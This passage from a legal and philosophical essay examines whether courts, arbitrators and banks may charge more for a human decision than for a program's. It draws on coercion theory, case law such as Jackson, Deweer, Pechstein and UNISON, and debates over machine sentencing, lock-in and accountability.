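When the court first charges £1,000 for a judge, litigants are worse off compared with both what normally happens and what they are morally owed. Twenty years later, everyone expects the fee, and a court that cut it to £800 would look generous compared with what normally happens. Only the moral baseline still supports the complaint, so the complaint depends on whether litigants were already owed a human decision.

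In England the state owes a litigant a judge, at least until Parliament changes the law. A bank doesn't owe a loan applicant a loan officer, so a lower interest rate for applicants who let its program decide is an offer. But in the EU and the UK the bank does owe human intervention to someone its program has refused, and a £50 charge for that would take away something the applicant is owed. In private arbitration, nobody has a right to a human arbitrator at last year's price. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not threatening them.

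A wrongful charge can also be too small to coerce anyone. On Alan Wertheimer's "two-pronged theory", as Kiener explains it, a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is entitled to give in to it. A court that owes people a human judge free of charge acts wrongly if it charges £5 for one, but a litigant who gave up the judge to save £5 could hardly claim to have had no choice. If the charge were £1,000 on a £2,000 claim, giving in would be reasonable.

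Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman's example is a person who offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from finding work elsewhere. A government that cut the number of judges and then offered a machine decision to people tired of waiting would be doing something similar. A company selling cheap machine arbitration would not, because it didn't cause the delay. Joel Feinberg went further and held that an offer can coerce even when the person making it has no control over the other's situation, if refusing would have unacceptable consequences. On that view, a builder who will go bankrupt without a quick decision may not be free to refuse the machine, even if the company offering it did nothing to cause the delay.

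Feinberg's view of the builder's situation is plausible, but it gives no reason to withdraw the offer. Withdrawing it would leave the builder still facing bankruptcy, with one less way to avoid it.

### A fee that presses on small claims

Suppose a tenant sues for a £2,000 deposit. She has a 60% chance of winning before a judge and a 50% chance before the court's program. On average the judge is worth £1,200 to her and the program £1,000, so if she cares only about the money, she will pay at most £200 more for the judge. With a £20,000 claim and the same chances, she would pay up to £2,000 more. In general:

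most she will pay for the human = (chance before the human − chance before the machine) × value of the claim

The table compares a flat extra charge of £500 for the judge with an extra charge of 5% of the claim.

| Claim | What the judge adds | Choice with a £500 charge | Choice with a 5% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800 | £80 | Program | Judge (£40) |
| £2,000 | £200 | Program | Judge (£100) |
| £5,000 | £500 | Either | Judge (£250) |
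| £20,000 | £2,000 | Judge | Judge (£1,000) |

The judge improves everyone's chances by the same ten percentage points, but on claims under £5,000 the flat charge is more than that improvement is worth, so people with those claims go to the program. The percentage charge is always half of what the judge adds to a claim's expected value. However, a judge's time costs no less for small claims, so people with large claims or taxpayers have to make up the difference.

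Refunding the charge to winners also helps. The tenant would then lose it only 40% of the time, and she would accept a charge of up to £500 on her £2,000 claim, since 0.6 × £2,000 − 0.4 × £500 = £1,000. But a refund doesn't help someone who can't raise £500 up front. That person couldn't pay for a judge on a £20,000 claim either, even though the charge would be well worth paying.

The calculation leaves out people who want a human for reasons other than winning, as the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study seemed to. They would pay more than £200 for one, and those who couldn't afford it would lose something that isn't reflected in the number of successful claims.

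In a dispute with two sides, one side's choice of a human also costs the other money. The American Arbitration Association says its AI Arbitrator saves 35–45%, which means ordinary arbitration costs roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. If a client refuses the machine, the builder has to pay for the slower procedure too. Making the client pay the whole difference would discourage those who only want delay, but it would also pressure honest clients with little money to accept the machine.

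### Penalties for choosing a jury

American courts have considered how far the state may reward people for giving up a protected procedure. Under the federal kidnapping law at issue in *United States v. Jackson* (1968), only a jury could impose the death penalty, so a defendant who pleaded guilty or let a judge try the case faced life in prison at most.

The government said the law was merciful because it confined executions to cases where a jury recommended one. The Supreme Court accepted that aim but struck down the death penalty clause, because Congress could have pursued mercy without penalising people who wanted a jury trial. Some states, for example, let a jury choose between death and life imprisonment no matter how the defendant had been convicted. For the Court, it was enough that the law "needlessly encourages" defendants to give up their rights, whether or not it coerced anybody.

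By this standard, a court would have to justify charging more for a judge. Suppose a judge's decision costs £400 to produce and the program's costs £20. A £380 difference in fees reflects the cost, and anything above that looks like a penalty. The court might be able to avoid even that difference, and the pressure it puts on litigants, but only by making somebody else pay. If 300 of every 1,000 litigants chose the judge, the total cost would be £134,000, and the court could charge everybody £134. Those who chose the program would then pay £114 more than their decisions cost. More people would also choose the judge, since it no longer cost them extra, and the common fee would rise towards £400.

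The government also suggested in *Jackson* that judges could refuse all guilty pleas and jury waivers. The Court declined, partly because this would force a full trial on defendants who would much rather avoid one. Instead, it removed the penalty and let defendants keep the choice. Similarly, if a human judge costs too much, the remedy is to lower the price, which doesn't require banning the program.

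Ten years later the same justice, Potter Stewart, wrote the majority opinion in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), which reached the opposite result. Paul Hayes faced two to ten years in prison for passing a forged instrument worth $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty and said that otherwise he would charge Hayes as a habitual criminal, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes went to trial, was convicted and received the life sentence. The Court upheld it by five votes to four, reasoning that plea bargaining involves no punishment as long as the accused is free to reject the offer.

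The justices in effect disagreed about the baseline. The majority started from the life sentence, because the evidence fully supported the more serious charge. On that view the five-year offer was a discount, just as it would have been if the prosecutor had brought that charge at the outset and then offered to drop it. Justice Blackmun's dissent started from the original charge, because in bringing it the prosecutor had already decided that the state didn't need anything harsher. The prosecutor also admitted that he added the second charge because Hayes wanted a trial.

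A court that sets a standard fee of £1,000 and takes off £900 for using the program charges the same as one that sets a standard fee of £100 and adds £900 for a judge. If the comparison starts from whichever fee the court calls standard, the court can turn any surcharge into a discount by renaming it.

In the later case *Corbitt v. New Jersey*, the Court said that no absolute rule forbids the state to encourage guilty pleas. It upheld a mandatory life sentence for a defendant who had gone to trial, although a plea might have brought him a shorter one. Nobody had assured Corbitt that a judge would accept a plea or be lenient. A published fee applies to everyone and makes the saving certain, so it resembles the kidnapping law more closely. But a £380 fee is far less severe than a death sentence, and these cases are better evidence of how judges reason about such pressure than of what a court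 would say about a civil fee.

### Consent under economic pressure

The European Court of Human Rights has examined financial pressure more closely. In *Case of Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), an inspector had found Julius Deweer, a butcher in Louvain, overcharging for pork. The prosecutor ordered him to close his shop within 48 hours and keep it closed until a court judged the offence, possibly months later, unless he paid 10,000 francs to settle. Deweer paid about a day later and wrote that he had done so only to limit his loss.

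The Court accepted that people may waive a trial by settling, and that ordinary fear of prosecution doesn't make a settlement invalid. Deweer probably wasn't very afraid of prosecution, since Belgian courts had acquitted many traders accused under the same pricing decree. He feared going months without income while he still had staff to pay. The Court found a "flagrant disproportion" between his two options and held that he had settled under constraint.

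Belgium argued that the settlement sum was modest. The Court thought this counted against Belgium, because the small payment made the pressure to settle almost irresistible. Likewise, a government can't defend a machine decision-maker by showing that it costs litigants almost nothing if a human judge is ruinously expensive. The machine's low price then makes it even harder to hold out for the judge.

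Speed skating's international federation required competitors to accept arbitration by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which later confirmed a two-year suspension of the German skater Claudia Pechstein. In *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that Pechstein had not freely consented to arbitration, because her only alternative was to stop earning a living from her sport at that level.

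The footballer Adrian Mutu, who owed damages to Chelsea, failed to show the same pressure. Football's rules allowed players to go to ordinary courts, and he had no evidence that other clubs would have refused to hire him without an arbitration clause. (He still kept his right to impartial arbitrators, because he had challenged one of them during the case and so had not clearly given that right up.)

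The Court contrasted both athletes with companies in earlier cases, including the construction group Eiffage, which could have turned down one contract and carried on building. If other clients will sign without a machine clause, the builder in the dispute over tiles is in Eiffage's position. A delivery driver is in Pechstein's position if every delivery company insists on such a clause. But Mutu's failure suggests that the driver would have to prove that they all do, perhaps by collecting the terms of every large company in the area.

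Pechstein was forced into arbitration. That did not by itself make the arbitration void, but it meant that the arbitration had to meet the standards of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, as if a law had imposed it. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The procedures followed by the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2018), the European Court found the sports tribunal independent enough but held that it should have given Pechstein a public hearing. A human panel can correct that by holding its hearings in public. If Vos is right that a machine probably isn't a "tribunal", a machine's defect would be harder to correct, and a finding of economic pressure might be fatal to the scheme.

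### Fees that stop people claiming

In July 2013 the British government began charging people to take their employers to an employment tribunal, which had been free. A single claimant paid £390 for simpler kinds of claim and £1,200 for the rest, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claims fell by 66 to 70%, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The price of Justice* (2017), and small claims, such as those for unpaid wages, fell by more.

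The UK Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The government had argued that people on low incomes could apply for a reduction and that winners could recover their fees. The Court replied that it had to consider the fees' effect in the real world. It held that low and middle-income households can't reasonably afford a fee if paying it means giving up an acceptable standard of living. Even an affordable fee can block access to justice if it makes bringing a claim "futile or irrational".

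Suppose an employer owes a worker £500 in holiday pay and the fee is £390. If she never recovers the fee, she needs a 78% chance of winning to break even. If the employer refunds it when she wins, she needs about 44%. The Court was sceptical about such refunds because the right of access belongs to people who lose as well as people who win. It also noted that ordinary court fees for small claims rise with the amount in dispute, while the tribunal fees did not.

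The judges also found the fees indirectly discriminatory, because women brought a larger share of the claims that cost £1,200. A charge for a human judge could have a similar effect. In the earlier example of two groups, humans recognised group A's valid claims more often than the machine did, so the charge would fall mainly on group A. In a real court, it might fall on people whose cases don't fit the form or who struggle to explain them in writing.

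A government that charged for a human judge but offered a free program could make an argument that was not available in 2017. It could say that it was not keeping anyone from justice, because anyone who couldn't afford the judge could use the program. This argument works only if the program counts as the kind of court people have a right to, which would make the judge an optional extra. Otherwise, the fee denies people who can't afford it the court the state owes them.

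The Supreme Court also rejected the idea that tribunals benefit only the people who use them. Other workers benefit when a tribunal enforces the law against an employer. Ford argues in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law* that the judgment matters for any system that relies on individuals to enforce their own employment or social rights. The £200 the tenant would pay for a judge measures what the judge is worth to her, but not what a ruling might be worth to other tenants with the same landlord.

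EU regulators have faced a commercial version of this question. In late 2023 Meta had European users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying a monthly subscription and consenting to tracking for advertising. A few months earlier the EU's Court of Justice had said that people who refuse tracking should have an equivalent alternative, for an appropriate fee if necessary. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that large platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options, and suggested adding a free version with less intrusive advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same arrangement, under a separate law on large digital platforms.

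A bank could also offer the kind of third option the Board suggested. If its program is free and seeing a loan officer costs £50, the bank might add a free appointment with a loan officer the following week. A charge for the loan officer is easier to defend than Meta's subscription, because Meta's fee replaced advertising income, whereas the bank has to pay the loan officer for their time.

### Waiting and bad service

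An organisation can also make the human option expensive by making people wait. Suppose the builder has a 50% chance of getting the $15,000 from a machine next week and a 60% chance of getting it from a human later. On average that is $7,500 soon or $9,000 later. If the builder has to borrow at 20% a year, $7,500 now is worth $9,000 in a year, so a one-year wait cancels the human's advantage. If the builder can borrow at 5%, the wait would have to be nearly four years to do the same.

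A flat fee puts pressure on people with small claims, but delay puts pressure on people who can't borrow cheaply, however large their claims. A poor litigant with a strong £20,000 case would therefore be affected by delay but not by a modest fee.

People who pay for a human decision may also get a poor one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes staff attorneys in the Los Angeles courts who review uncontested debt claims. They have an average of four minutes a case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. A debtor who paid extra for this review would get little for the money. In the paper's experiment, people who used an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than people who worked without it. A court can therefore use cheap software to improve human decisions, as well as offering it as an alternative to them.

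Neglect is harder to prove than a fee. A benefits office that wants claimants to use its program can keep the human option free but answer the telephone only two hours a day. One check is the length of the queue. If a third of litigants move to the program and the number of judges stays the same, the wait for a judge should get shorter. If it gets longer, either the court has moved its judges elsewhere or many more people are suing, as Briggs expects, and the court should have to show which.

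### When refusing counts against people

Refusing the machine can put people at a disadvantage even when the human decision-maker charges nothing and is quick and competent. Suppose five job applicants would be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points to an employer. Each knows their own number, but the employer can learn it only from a machine assessment. Anyone who skips the assessment sees a manager, who assumes they are average and gives them a 3.

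Applicants 4 and 5 take the assessment because it will rate them above the group's average of 3. The manager then realises that the remaining applicants average only 2, so applicant 3 takes it too. The last two average 1.5, so applicant 2 also chooses the machine. Only applicant 1 is left with the manager, who can infer that this applicant rates a 1. Economists call this process unravelling. Nobody has threatened anyone, and each person who chose the machine was better off, but by the end the human option is useless to everyone.

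The process depends on strong assumptions, including that the assessment has no drawbacks for applicants. Suppose being assessed is unpleasant enough to cancel out 1.2 points for each of them. Applicants 5 and 4 still choose it, but applicant 3 would get 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 that the manager gives to those who are left. The process therefore stops with three people still choosing the human.

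Another assumption is that the machine is accurate. If it wrongly rates a strong applicant as a 2, she has good reason to refuse it, but the manager will take her for one of the weak applicants who refuse. The people who most need the human option are those the machine misjudges, and unravelling makes them look weak for choosing it.

In car insurance the process seems to stop early. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered customers a chance at a discount if they let it track their driving for a time. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts, and those who did became about 30% safer while they were tracked. But many drivers stayed out, apparently because they disliked the trouble or the tracking. The insurer had to offer large discounts to attract people, and it could not freely raise prices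 for everyone else because they could switch to a competitor.

Competition protects people who refuse there, and a job applicant has some of that protection if other employers are hiring. A litigant can't take the case to a rival court, so the court should hide who refused, as a cautious employer would. The judge in the dispute over the tiles will know that someone turned down the program but needn't know whether it was the builder or the client. Courts also need to tell litigants in advance that refusing won't count against them, as American courts already do when they offer a magistrate judge.

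### If the cheap machine disappears

In *AI Arbitration*, a post published by Georgetown's law school, Gorer (2026) warns of a two-tier system in which expensive disputes keep human arbitrators and cheap ones go to AI. In the tenant's example, a flat £500 charge is enough to split the claims at £5,000, so such a system could arise without anyone planning it.

Courts already have two tiers, in that they give small claims less time than large ones. If a program became the lower tier, the people with the most influence would stop using it, which might be new. Wealthy litigants and their lawyers complain effectively when judges are slow or careless. If they never appear before the program, the people who do will have more trouble getting it fixed.

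Gorer also gives the opposing argument that lower costs could open arbitration to individuals and small businesses who now go without. Suppose the tenant's claim is worth £800 and the judge costs £500. If she has a 60% chance of winning before the judge, her expected award is £480, which is less than the fee, so she doesn't sue. A program that charges £50 and gives her a 50% chance would leave her with an expected £350 after the fee. Banning the program in the name of equal treatment would mean that she gets no decision and her landlord keeps the deposit.

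This is a good argument against a ban but a poor one for leaving the judge's fee at £500. A free program can also hide the harm a fee does. In the *UNISON* case, the fall in the number of claims was the evidence that the fees kept people out. If the government had offered a free program at the same time, people might have kept bringing claims in much the same numbers, and the statistics would have given little sign that the fees were keeping people from a judge.

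The judge's fee should therefore be tested as if the program didn't exist, by asking whether a person with an £800 claim could sensibly bring it to a judge. If she could, the court can make the program as cheap as it likes, because the program only gives her an extra option. In the table, a 5% charge would meet this test. She would pay £40 for the judge and come out £440 ahead on average, compared with £350 from the program.

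Somebody has to cover the rest of the judge's £400 cost. If 100,000 people a year chose a judge for claims of this size, the bill would be £36 million, which legislators may decide not to pay. The program might still be better than nothing for the tenant, but agreeing to use it would be no evidence that she preferred it to a judge.

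## Are there decisions nobody should be able to hand to a machine?

A man has pleaded guilty to burgling a house. Three judges share the sentencing at his court. For a case like his, one usually gives 12 months in prison, another 24 and the third 36, and he won't know which judge he has until the morning of the hearing. The court also has a program that always gives 24 months for such a case. He would rather be sure of 24 months than run a one-in-three risk of 36, so he asks for the program.

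In October 2025, Vos asked whether offenders should have this choice and left his audience to decide. Suppose Parliament changes the law to allow it, and the prosecution and the court both approve, as the American waiver cases suggest they would have to. The burglar has a good lawyer, has seen how the program's sentences compare with the judges', and gets no sentence discount for using it. His choice is then about as free and informed as a choice can be, so any reason for refusing it must rest on something other than the quality of his consent.

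Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, seems to see no reason in principle to stop competent businesses from agreeing to machine arbitration. But a prison sentence affects more people than a business contract does. When a burglar is sentenced, the householder has an interest in the decision, and so does the burglar's six-year-old daughter, who will live without her father while he is in prison.

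The *Schor* case, about the broker's counterclaim, offers a way to sort the objections. Schor could waive his own protection but not the one that belonged to the courts. Likewise, the burglar can do without a human judge if the judge is there only for his benefit. If the judge also protects other people, the burglar's consent waives only his own protection, not theirs.

### Huq's four grounds

In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers four principles that might entitle people to a human decision and rejects them all. He doesn't address whether people may give up such a right, but if nothing supports the right, a court has little reason to force a human judge on a burglar who would prefer a machine.

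One possible ground is accuracy. Huq replies that courts have never promised a correct result in every case. Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves room for some wrongful convictions, and the law requires only that the system as a whole keep its errors low enough. On tasks that humans and machines can both do, machines often make fewer errors. Huq worries that those errors may fall more heavily on one group, but returning to human deciders can leave the same imbalance and add more errors. The accuracy argument hardly applies to the burglar, since nobody can say whether 12, 24 or 36 months is the accurate sentence.

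Another is the person's interest in taking part. Some people think that facing a human decision-maker is a matter of dignity, however the case turns out, but Huq doubts it. In a welfare office or a busy criminal court, people may have to lay out their failings before a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them. An impersonal machine might preserve more of their dignity. He mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

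Huq offers the chatbot only as a suggestion, and in the robot court experiments people rated the human procedure as fairer. But his point is enough reason to reject a rule that assumes a human always shows more respect, since a burglar with a heroin habit may well prefer that a judge not discuss it in front of a public gallery.

Taking part can also change the result, because people know things that the file leaves out. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman seeking federal housing help, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would repair the system instead of giving everyone in Taylor's position a human decision, because humans who overrule a good system can introduce errors of their own. He gives the example of the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Judges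 had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges, the kind of variation the burglar is trying to escape, then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq doubts that the increase came from judges fitting sentences more closely to offenders.

Another argument for reserving some decisions for humans is that the state should perhaps punish people only for stated reasons, and only as individuals. Huq answers that officials make many decisions without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. With a machine, the designers' reasons come earlier, when they choose what it should measure and which data it should learn from. A machine can also consider individual facts, and human judgment relies on generalisations too.

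Huq does accept a distinction between observing a fact and inferring it from the odds. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue, while the owner, who is out, guesses blue from the odds. Had the screen been red, the friend would have known and the owner would still have guessed blue. Huq thinks odds are good enough for predictions, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial. They work less well for deciding what somebody did, because people have no reason to behave if they would be punished anyway. The burglar has admitted the crime, so the program doesn't need odds to decide whether he did it. But it should measure his blame by what he took and broke, not by what burglars from his postcode usually take and break.

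The last ground Huq considers for a right to a human decision is its effect on other people. Keeping a human in each decision might slow the state's use of force, limit the power of those who own the machines, or let the law keep developing. He accepts that these aims could justify human decision-makers in particular places, but not an individual right, because scattered individuals may not use it, and audits or direct limits on power would work better. By the same reasoning, the burglar can't be relied on to keep such a right for the public's benefit. Where the public does need human judges, a fixed rule would protect it better than a right that each offender can waive.

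Huq rejects a right to a human decision, but he doesn't think machines should make every decision. He thinks a machine needs enough past cases and something definite to predict, and he excludes decisions with an ethical component, which covers much of what courts do. He presented this as a limit of the technology. Since then, language models have become able to apply open-ended legal standards and write out reasons, but there is still no measure of the right criminal sentence for them to predict.

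### Someone who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that whoever passes judgment should be someone who could one day be judged themselves, regardless of whether humans or machines judge better. Such a person judges knowing they could have been the defendant, and the defendant is then subject to a community that applies its rules to itself. Their main example is the criminal jury. Because a program can't go to prison, they conclude that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they hold that some robotic judging should not occur at all.

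Real judges meet this standard only loosely. A judge could in theory burgle a house but is unlikely to be sentenced for it. Role reversal may also matter mainly because people who could face a rule themselves are less likely to make it cruel. A court might get much of that benefit without role reversal if it could hold the program to sentences that members of the public would accept for themselves.

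Defendants can already give up a jury, the institution that best fits the theory that people should be judged by those who could be put on trial themselves. But they are then tried by a judge, who could also be put on trial, so the jury cases don't settle whether defendants may choose a machine. The cases do suggest that judgment by one's peers is at least partly a protection that belongs to the defendant. Self-government belongs to the whole community, so a defendant can't waive it for everyone else. But it is an ideal for the system as a whole, and a few hundred defendants choosing a machine each year would hardly end it.

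In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. If a court set the program to take four months off a sentence for a dependent child or a serious illness, everyone who met the condition could claim the reduction, and mercy is usually understood as something a person has no claim to. Huq uses the same feature of mercy to argue against a right to a human decision, since nobody can have a right to a favour.

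Both arguments can be correct, and together they leave the burglar free to choose. He gives up the hope of mercy in return for protection against severity, which is a reasonable trade to make for himself. But his daughter, who might have gained more than he would from a judge's mercy, has not agreed to it.

### Reasons that persuade

The burglar might also agree to go without an explanation. Meliniotis (2026) points out in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* that the parties to an English arbitration can already agree to an award without reasons, and that courts will generally enforce it. In a criminal case, though, an appeal court needs the reasons to find mistakes, and the householder may want to know why the burglar got 24 months and not 36. The program should therefore have to give reasons whether or not the burglar wants them.

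In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that courts should in principle accept a program as a judge if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and was secure against hacking. The program would be assessed on its written reasons, regardless of how it arrived at them. This test has the merit of treating humans and machines alike, since nobody can directly observe how a human judge reaches a decision either.

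But readers judge a persuasive opinion one case at a time. Suppose the program gives 22 months to burglars from one neighbourhood and 26 to burglars from another for the same conduct. Readers could find every opinion convincing and never notice the difference. A court that used Volokh's test would also need to audit the program with paired files, as one would a hiring model. Readers who haven't seen the evidence also can't tell when a persuasive opinion misstates it.

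Meliniotis would reject the test itself. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he argues that a judgment gets its authority from a person who can sincerely call it their best view of what justice requires. A program can give reasons without believing them. But if the reasons are sound and the sentence follows from them, it is not clear what the burglar loses. A judge may also decide the length of a sentence first and find the reasons afterwards, and Meliniotis concedes that human decision-makers are often opaque.

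### Punishments that consent can't justify

The state refuses some requests however sincere they are. An offender who dreads prison can't ask an English court for a flogging instead, and no judge would let him settle his sentence by throwing dice. These refusals partly protect people from pressure, but they also reflect a view that the state should not do some things even to people who agree to them. Huq illustrates the underlying idea with a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. It struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft in some circumstances, because the law treated people as objects. If a machine sentence treated the burglar as an object, his agreement would not obviously make it acceptable.

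The comparison with flogging is weak because flogging is wrong as a punishment, whereas the program would impose a prison term that one of the judges might also have given. Sentencing by dice is wrong because the result has nothing to do with the crime, but the program responds to the damage, the value of the goods and the offender's record. The court's method of assigning judges is closer to dice than the program is, because it can triple the burglar's sentence by luck.

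Condemnation is a better reason not to let an offender waive a human judge. Sentencing is supposed to publicly condemn him for what he did, and a program is not a member of the community he wronged. If he chooses a program to avoid facing a judge, he escapes that condemnation. His consent doesn't answer this objection, because the condemnation isn't for his benefit.

Alternatively, a judge could preside, explain why the burglary was wrong and then announce the program's sentence of 24 months. This would be uncomfortable for a judge who thought the crime deserved 36 months, since the length of a sentence is part of how a court expresses blame. Judges already face this discomfort when a statute fixes the sentence.

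### The householder and the daughter

In a civil dispute, the other side can protect itself by refusing the machine. In a criminal case the prosecution can refuse, but it represents the public and may not share the householder's concerns.

The householder has no right to pick the sentence, but can fairly object if the burglar uses the choice to get a lighter one. Suppose offenders learn which judge they have before they choose. Those who draw the 36-month judge will switch to the program's 24 months, and the others have no reason to switch. The average sentence falls from 24 months to 20, which is (12 + 24 + 24) ÷ 3. If offenders have to choose before the court assigns a judge, the average stays at 24 and the program only removes the uncertainty for those who choose it.

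The timing doesn't prevent every kind of shopping. Perhaps this burglar took a dead child's photographs, which would lead any of the judges to add six months, while the program counts only their resale value. Burglars in such cases would choose the program for that reason. The prosecution therefore has to be able to refuse the program in a particular case, and to see how it treats unusual facts before agreeing to its use.

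The householder may also want somebody to listen. In his April 2026 lecture, Vos said that justice depends as much on people's confidence in the system as on the precise outcome, and that people need far longer to accept a decision than a machine needs to make one. A sentence that arrives seconds after the householder has described the break-in may look as though nobody considered what they said. A hearing before a judge would help if what the householder says can still affect the sentence. Otherwise it would be the kind of empty procedure Chen and colleagues warned about.

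The daughter's position is harder, because her father decides for her and his interests are not quite the same as hers. The program may take a dependent child into account but have no way to include the fact that the grandmother who would look after her is about to go into hospital. A judge could hear that and delay or suspend the sentence. The court should not let her father give up this protection for her. It could have a judge look into the effect on any children first, and refuse the program where the effect is unusual.

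Custody disputes raise the same problem more sharply, because both parents may agree to a machine but the child will live with the result. Parents often settle custody between themselves, so it seems harmless for them to ask a program for a suggestion and adopt it if both think it wise. But if the program's ruling is binding and one parent comes to believe it will hurt the child, the parents' earlier agreement to use the program is a poor reason to enforce it.

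### What thousands of choices do together

One burglar's choice to be sentenced by a machine has almost no effect on the law, but ten thousand such choices might. Owen Fiss made an older version of this argument in *Against Settlement* (1984), where he argued that courts exist partly to explain and enforce public values and can't do so in cases that the parties settle. He compared settlement to plea bargaining. But the law already lets many defendants bargain their way out of trials, and the public loses those rulings too. If that loss doesn't justify banning guilty pleas, it can't by itself justify refusing to let a defendant choose a machine sentence.

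Besides removing cases from the courts, machines may make the law harder to change. Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that turning legal rules into code gives them a new kind of permanence. Human judges notice when attitudes change and adjust how they apply a rule, while a program applies the choices its designers made earlier, perhaps in a different place. Crootof points out that even a speed limit is less clear than it looks once somebody has to program its enforcement. Vos similarly worries that a machine's judgment reflects the state of intelligence at one moment, and that later generations may lose the ability to check it.

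Suppose that the average burglary sentence is 24 months, and that attitudes change so that judges now think 18 is right. If judges sentence everybody, the average soon falls to 18. Now suppose that a program sentences a share s of burglars, and that each year it repeats the previous year's average, including the sentences it gave itself. Then:

average after n years = 18 + 6 × sⁿ

If the program handles 90% of cases, the average sentence is 23.4 months after one year and takes nearly seven years to fall halfway from 24 to 18 months. If the program handles half of cases, that takes one year. If nobody updates the program, its sentences stay at 24 months.

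The burglar can't consent to this on behalf of future offenders, who may serve longer sentences because of it. But the court could limit the program's share of cases without refusing everyone, and choose by lot if too many people applied. Code can also change faster than judges do. If Parliament cut the burglary tariff to 18 months, a technician could update the program the same afternoon, while the judge who gives 36 months might take longer to adjust. Lock-in therefore mainly threatens gradual changes that happen without legislation.

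The change could also affect what people want from courts. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to shift courts from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice", which values standard rules. They expect the greatest effect in areas such as criminal law and appeals. If the public got used to uniform sentences, a judge who made an exception might seem unfair. They also argue, as Crootof notes, that companies selling machine judges will have a reason to emphasise the failings of human ones. Later offenders who wanted discretion might then find that judges had stopped using it. A cap on the program's share would slow this change but probably not stop it.

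A single program can also repeat the same mistake. Suppose the police have confused 1,000 offenders with namesakes who have worse records, and each offender faces decisions on bail, sentence and parole. If three officials decide separately and each misses the confusion 20% of the time, there will be about 600 wrong decisions. About 488 people will suffer at least one, but only eight will suffer all three. If the same program makes all three decisions and misses the same people every time, there will still be 600 wrong decisions, but 200 people will suffer all three.

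The program harms fewer people but harms them at every stage, so it is not obvious which is worse. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman discuss the same pattern in hiring and lending in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that one arbitrary mistake need not wrong anybody, but that a system that shuts the same people out everywhere does. The burglar could accept this risk for himself, and would be wise to insist on a fresh choice at each stage. The public has a separate interest in decision-makers being able to disagree. When a parole official disagrees with the sentencing judge, somebody may look at the record again, but a program that makes both decisions the same way gives no such warning. However, as Huq observes of bias, a fault is easier to correct in one system than across many officials.

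### Who answers for the sentence

Meliniotis argues that a binding judgment must have a responsible human author and a process the courts can supervise, and that the parties cannot waive either condition. By a responsible human, he means a named person who puts their reputation behind the result, must disclose conflicts of interest, and can learn from criticism. That person need not be liable for mistakes, since English judges generally can't be sued over their rulings. Human biases also vary from judge to judge, while a single program would apply the same biases to everyone, with no individual behind it. Meliniotis is writing about construction disputes, where the parties want the state's help in collecting money. His argument is stronger for criminal sentencing, where the state locks somebody up.

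Suppose the program gives the burglar 36 months because it read £200 of damage as £20,000. The developer can say it only wrote the software, and the judge who announced the sentence can say the number came from the program. The burglar accepted the risk of mistakes, but he can hardly have accepted that nobody would have to explain them. The public has a stake too, because people can't vote out a program, promote it or complain about it.

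Meliniotis describes how an algorithm already sets instalments in the English courts' online service for small money claims when a debtor admits a debt but asks for time to pay. Anyone dissatisfied can ask a judge to reconsider. This seems acceptable because the sums follow from the debtor's finances and a judge will take responsibility on request. A few extra months in prison are harder to put right, since a burglar may have served them before a judge reviews his case.

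A senior judge could also answer for the program as a whole by approving it, publishing its results and explaining its failures in public. Meliniotis considers it a legal fiction to hold a developer or an institution responsible for a machine's decisions, and the senior judge would not have decided the burglar's case. But heads of hospitals and police forces answer for many acts they didn't perform, and their position gives them a reason to prevent the next mistake. A senior judge in that position would meet the public's interest better than a judge who signs 1,000 sentences without reading them.

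Nobody seems close to trying this. Legal Futures reports that an international forum of commercial courts is drawing up principles for machine-made decisions, but only for commercial and arbitration cases.

If a court did try, ordinary burglary would be a sensible place to start. Some objections remain even if the burglar consents, because they concern the householder, the daughter, the development of the law and the need for someone to be accountable, but a court could meet most of them by attaching conditions to the choice. Murder is different because a court may have thousands of past burglaries to test a program against but only a handful of killings that resemble the one before it, so the program would be least tested on the cases with the longest sentences. Capping its share of cases wouldn't help, because each unusual killing may raise a question that no judge has yet answered. A murderer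 who asked for the program should get a judge, even if the request was entirely free and informed.

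## Does a right to human review make the choice safe?

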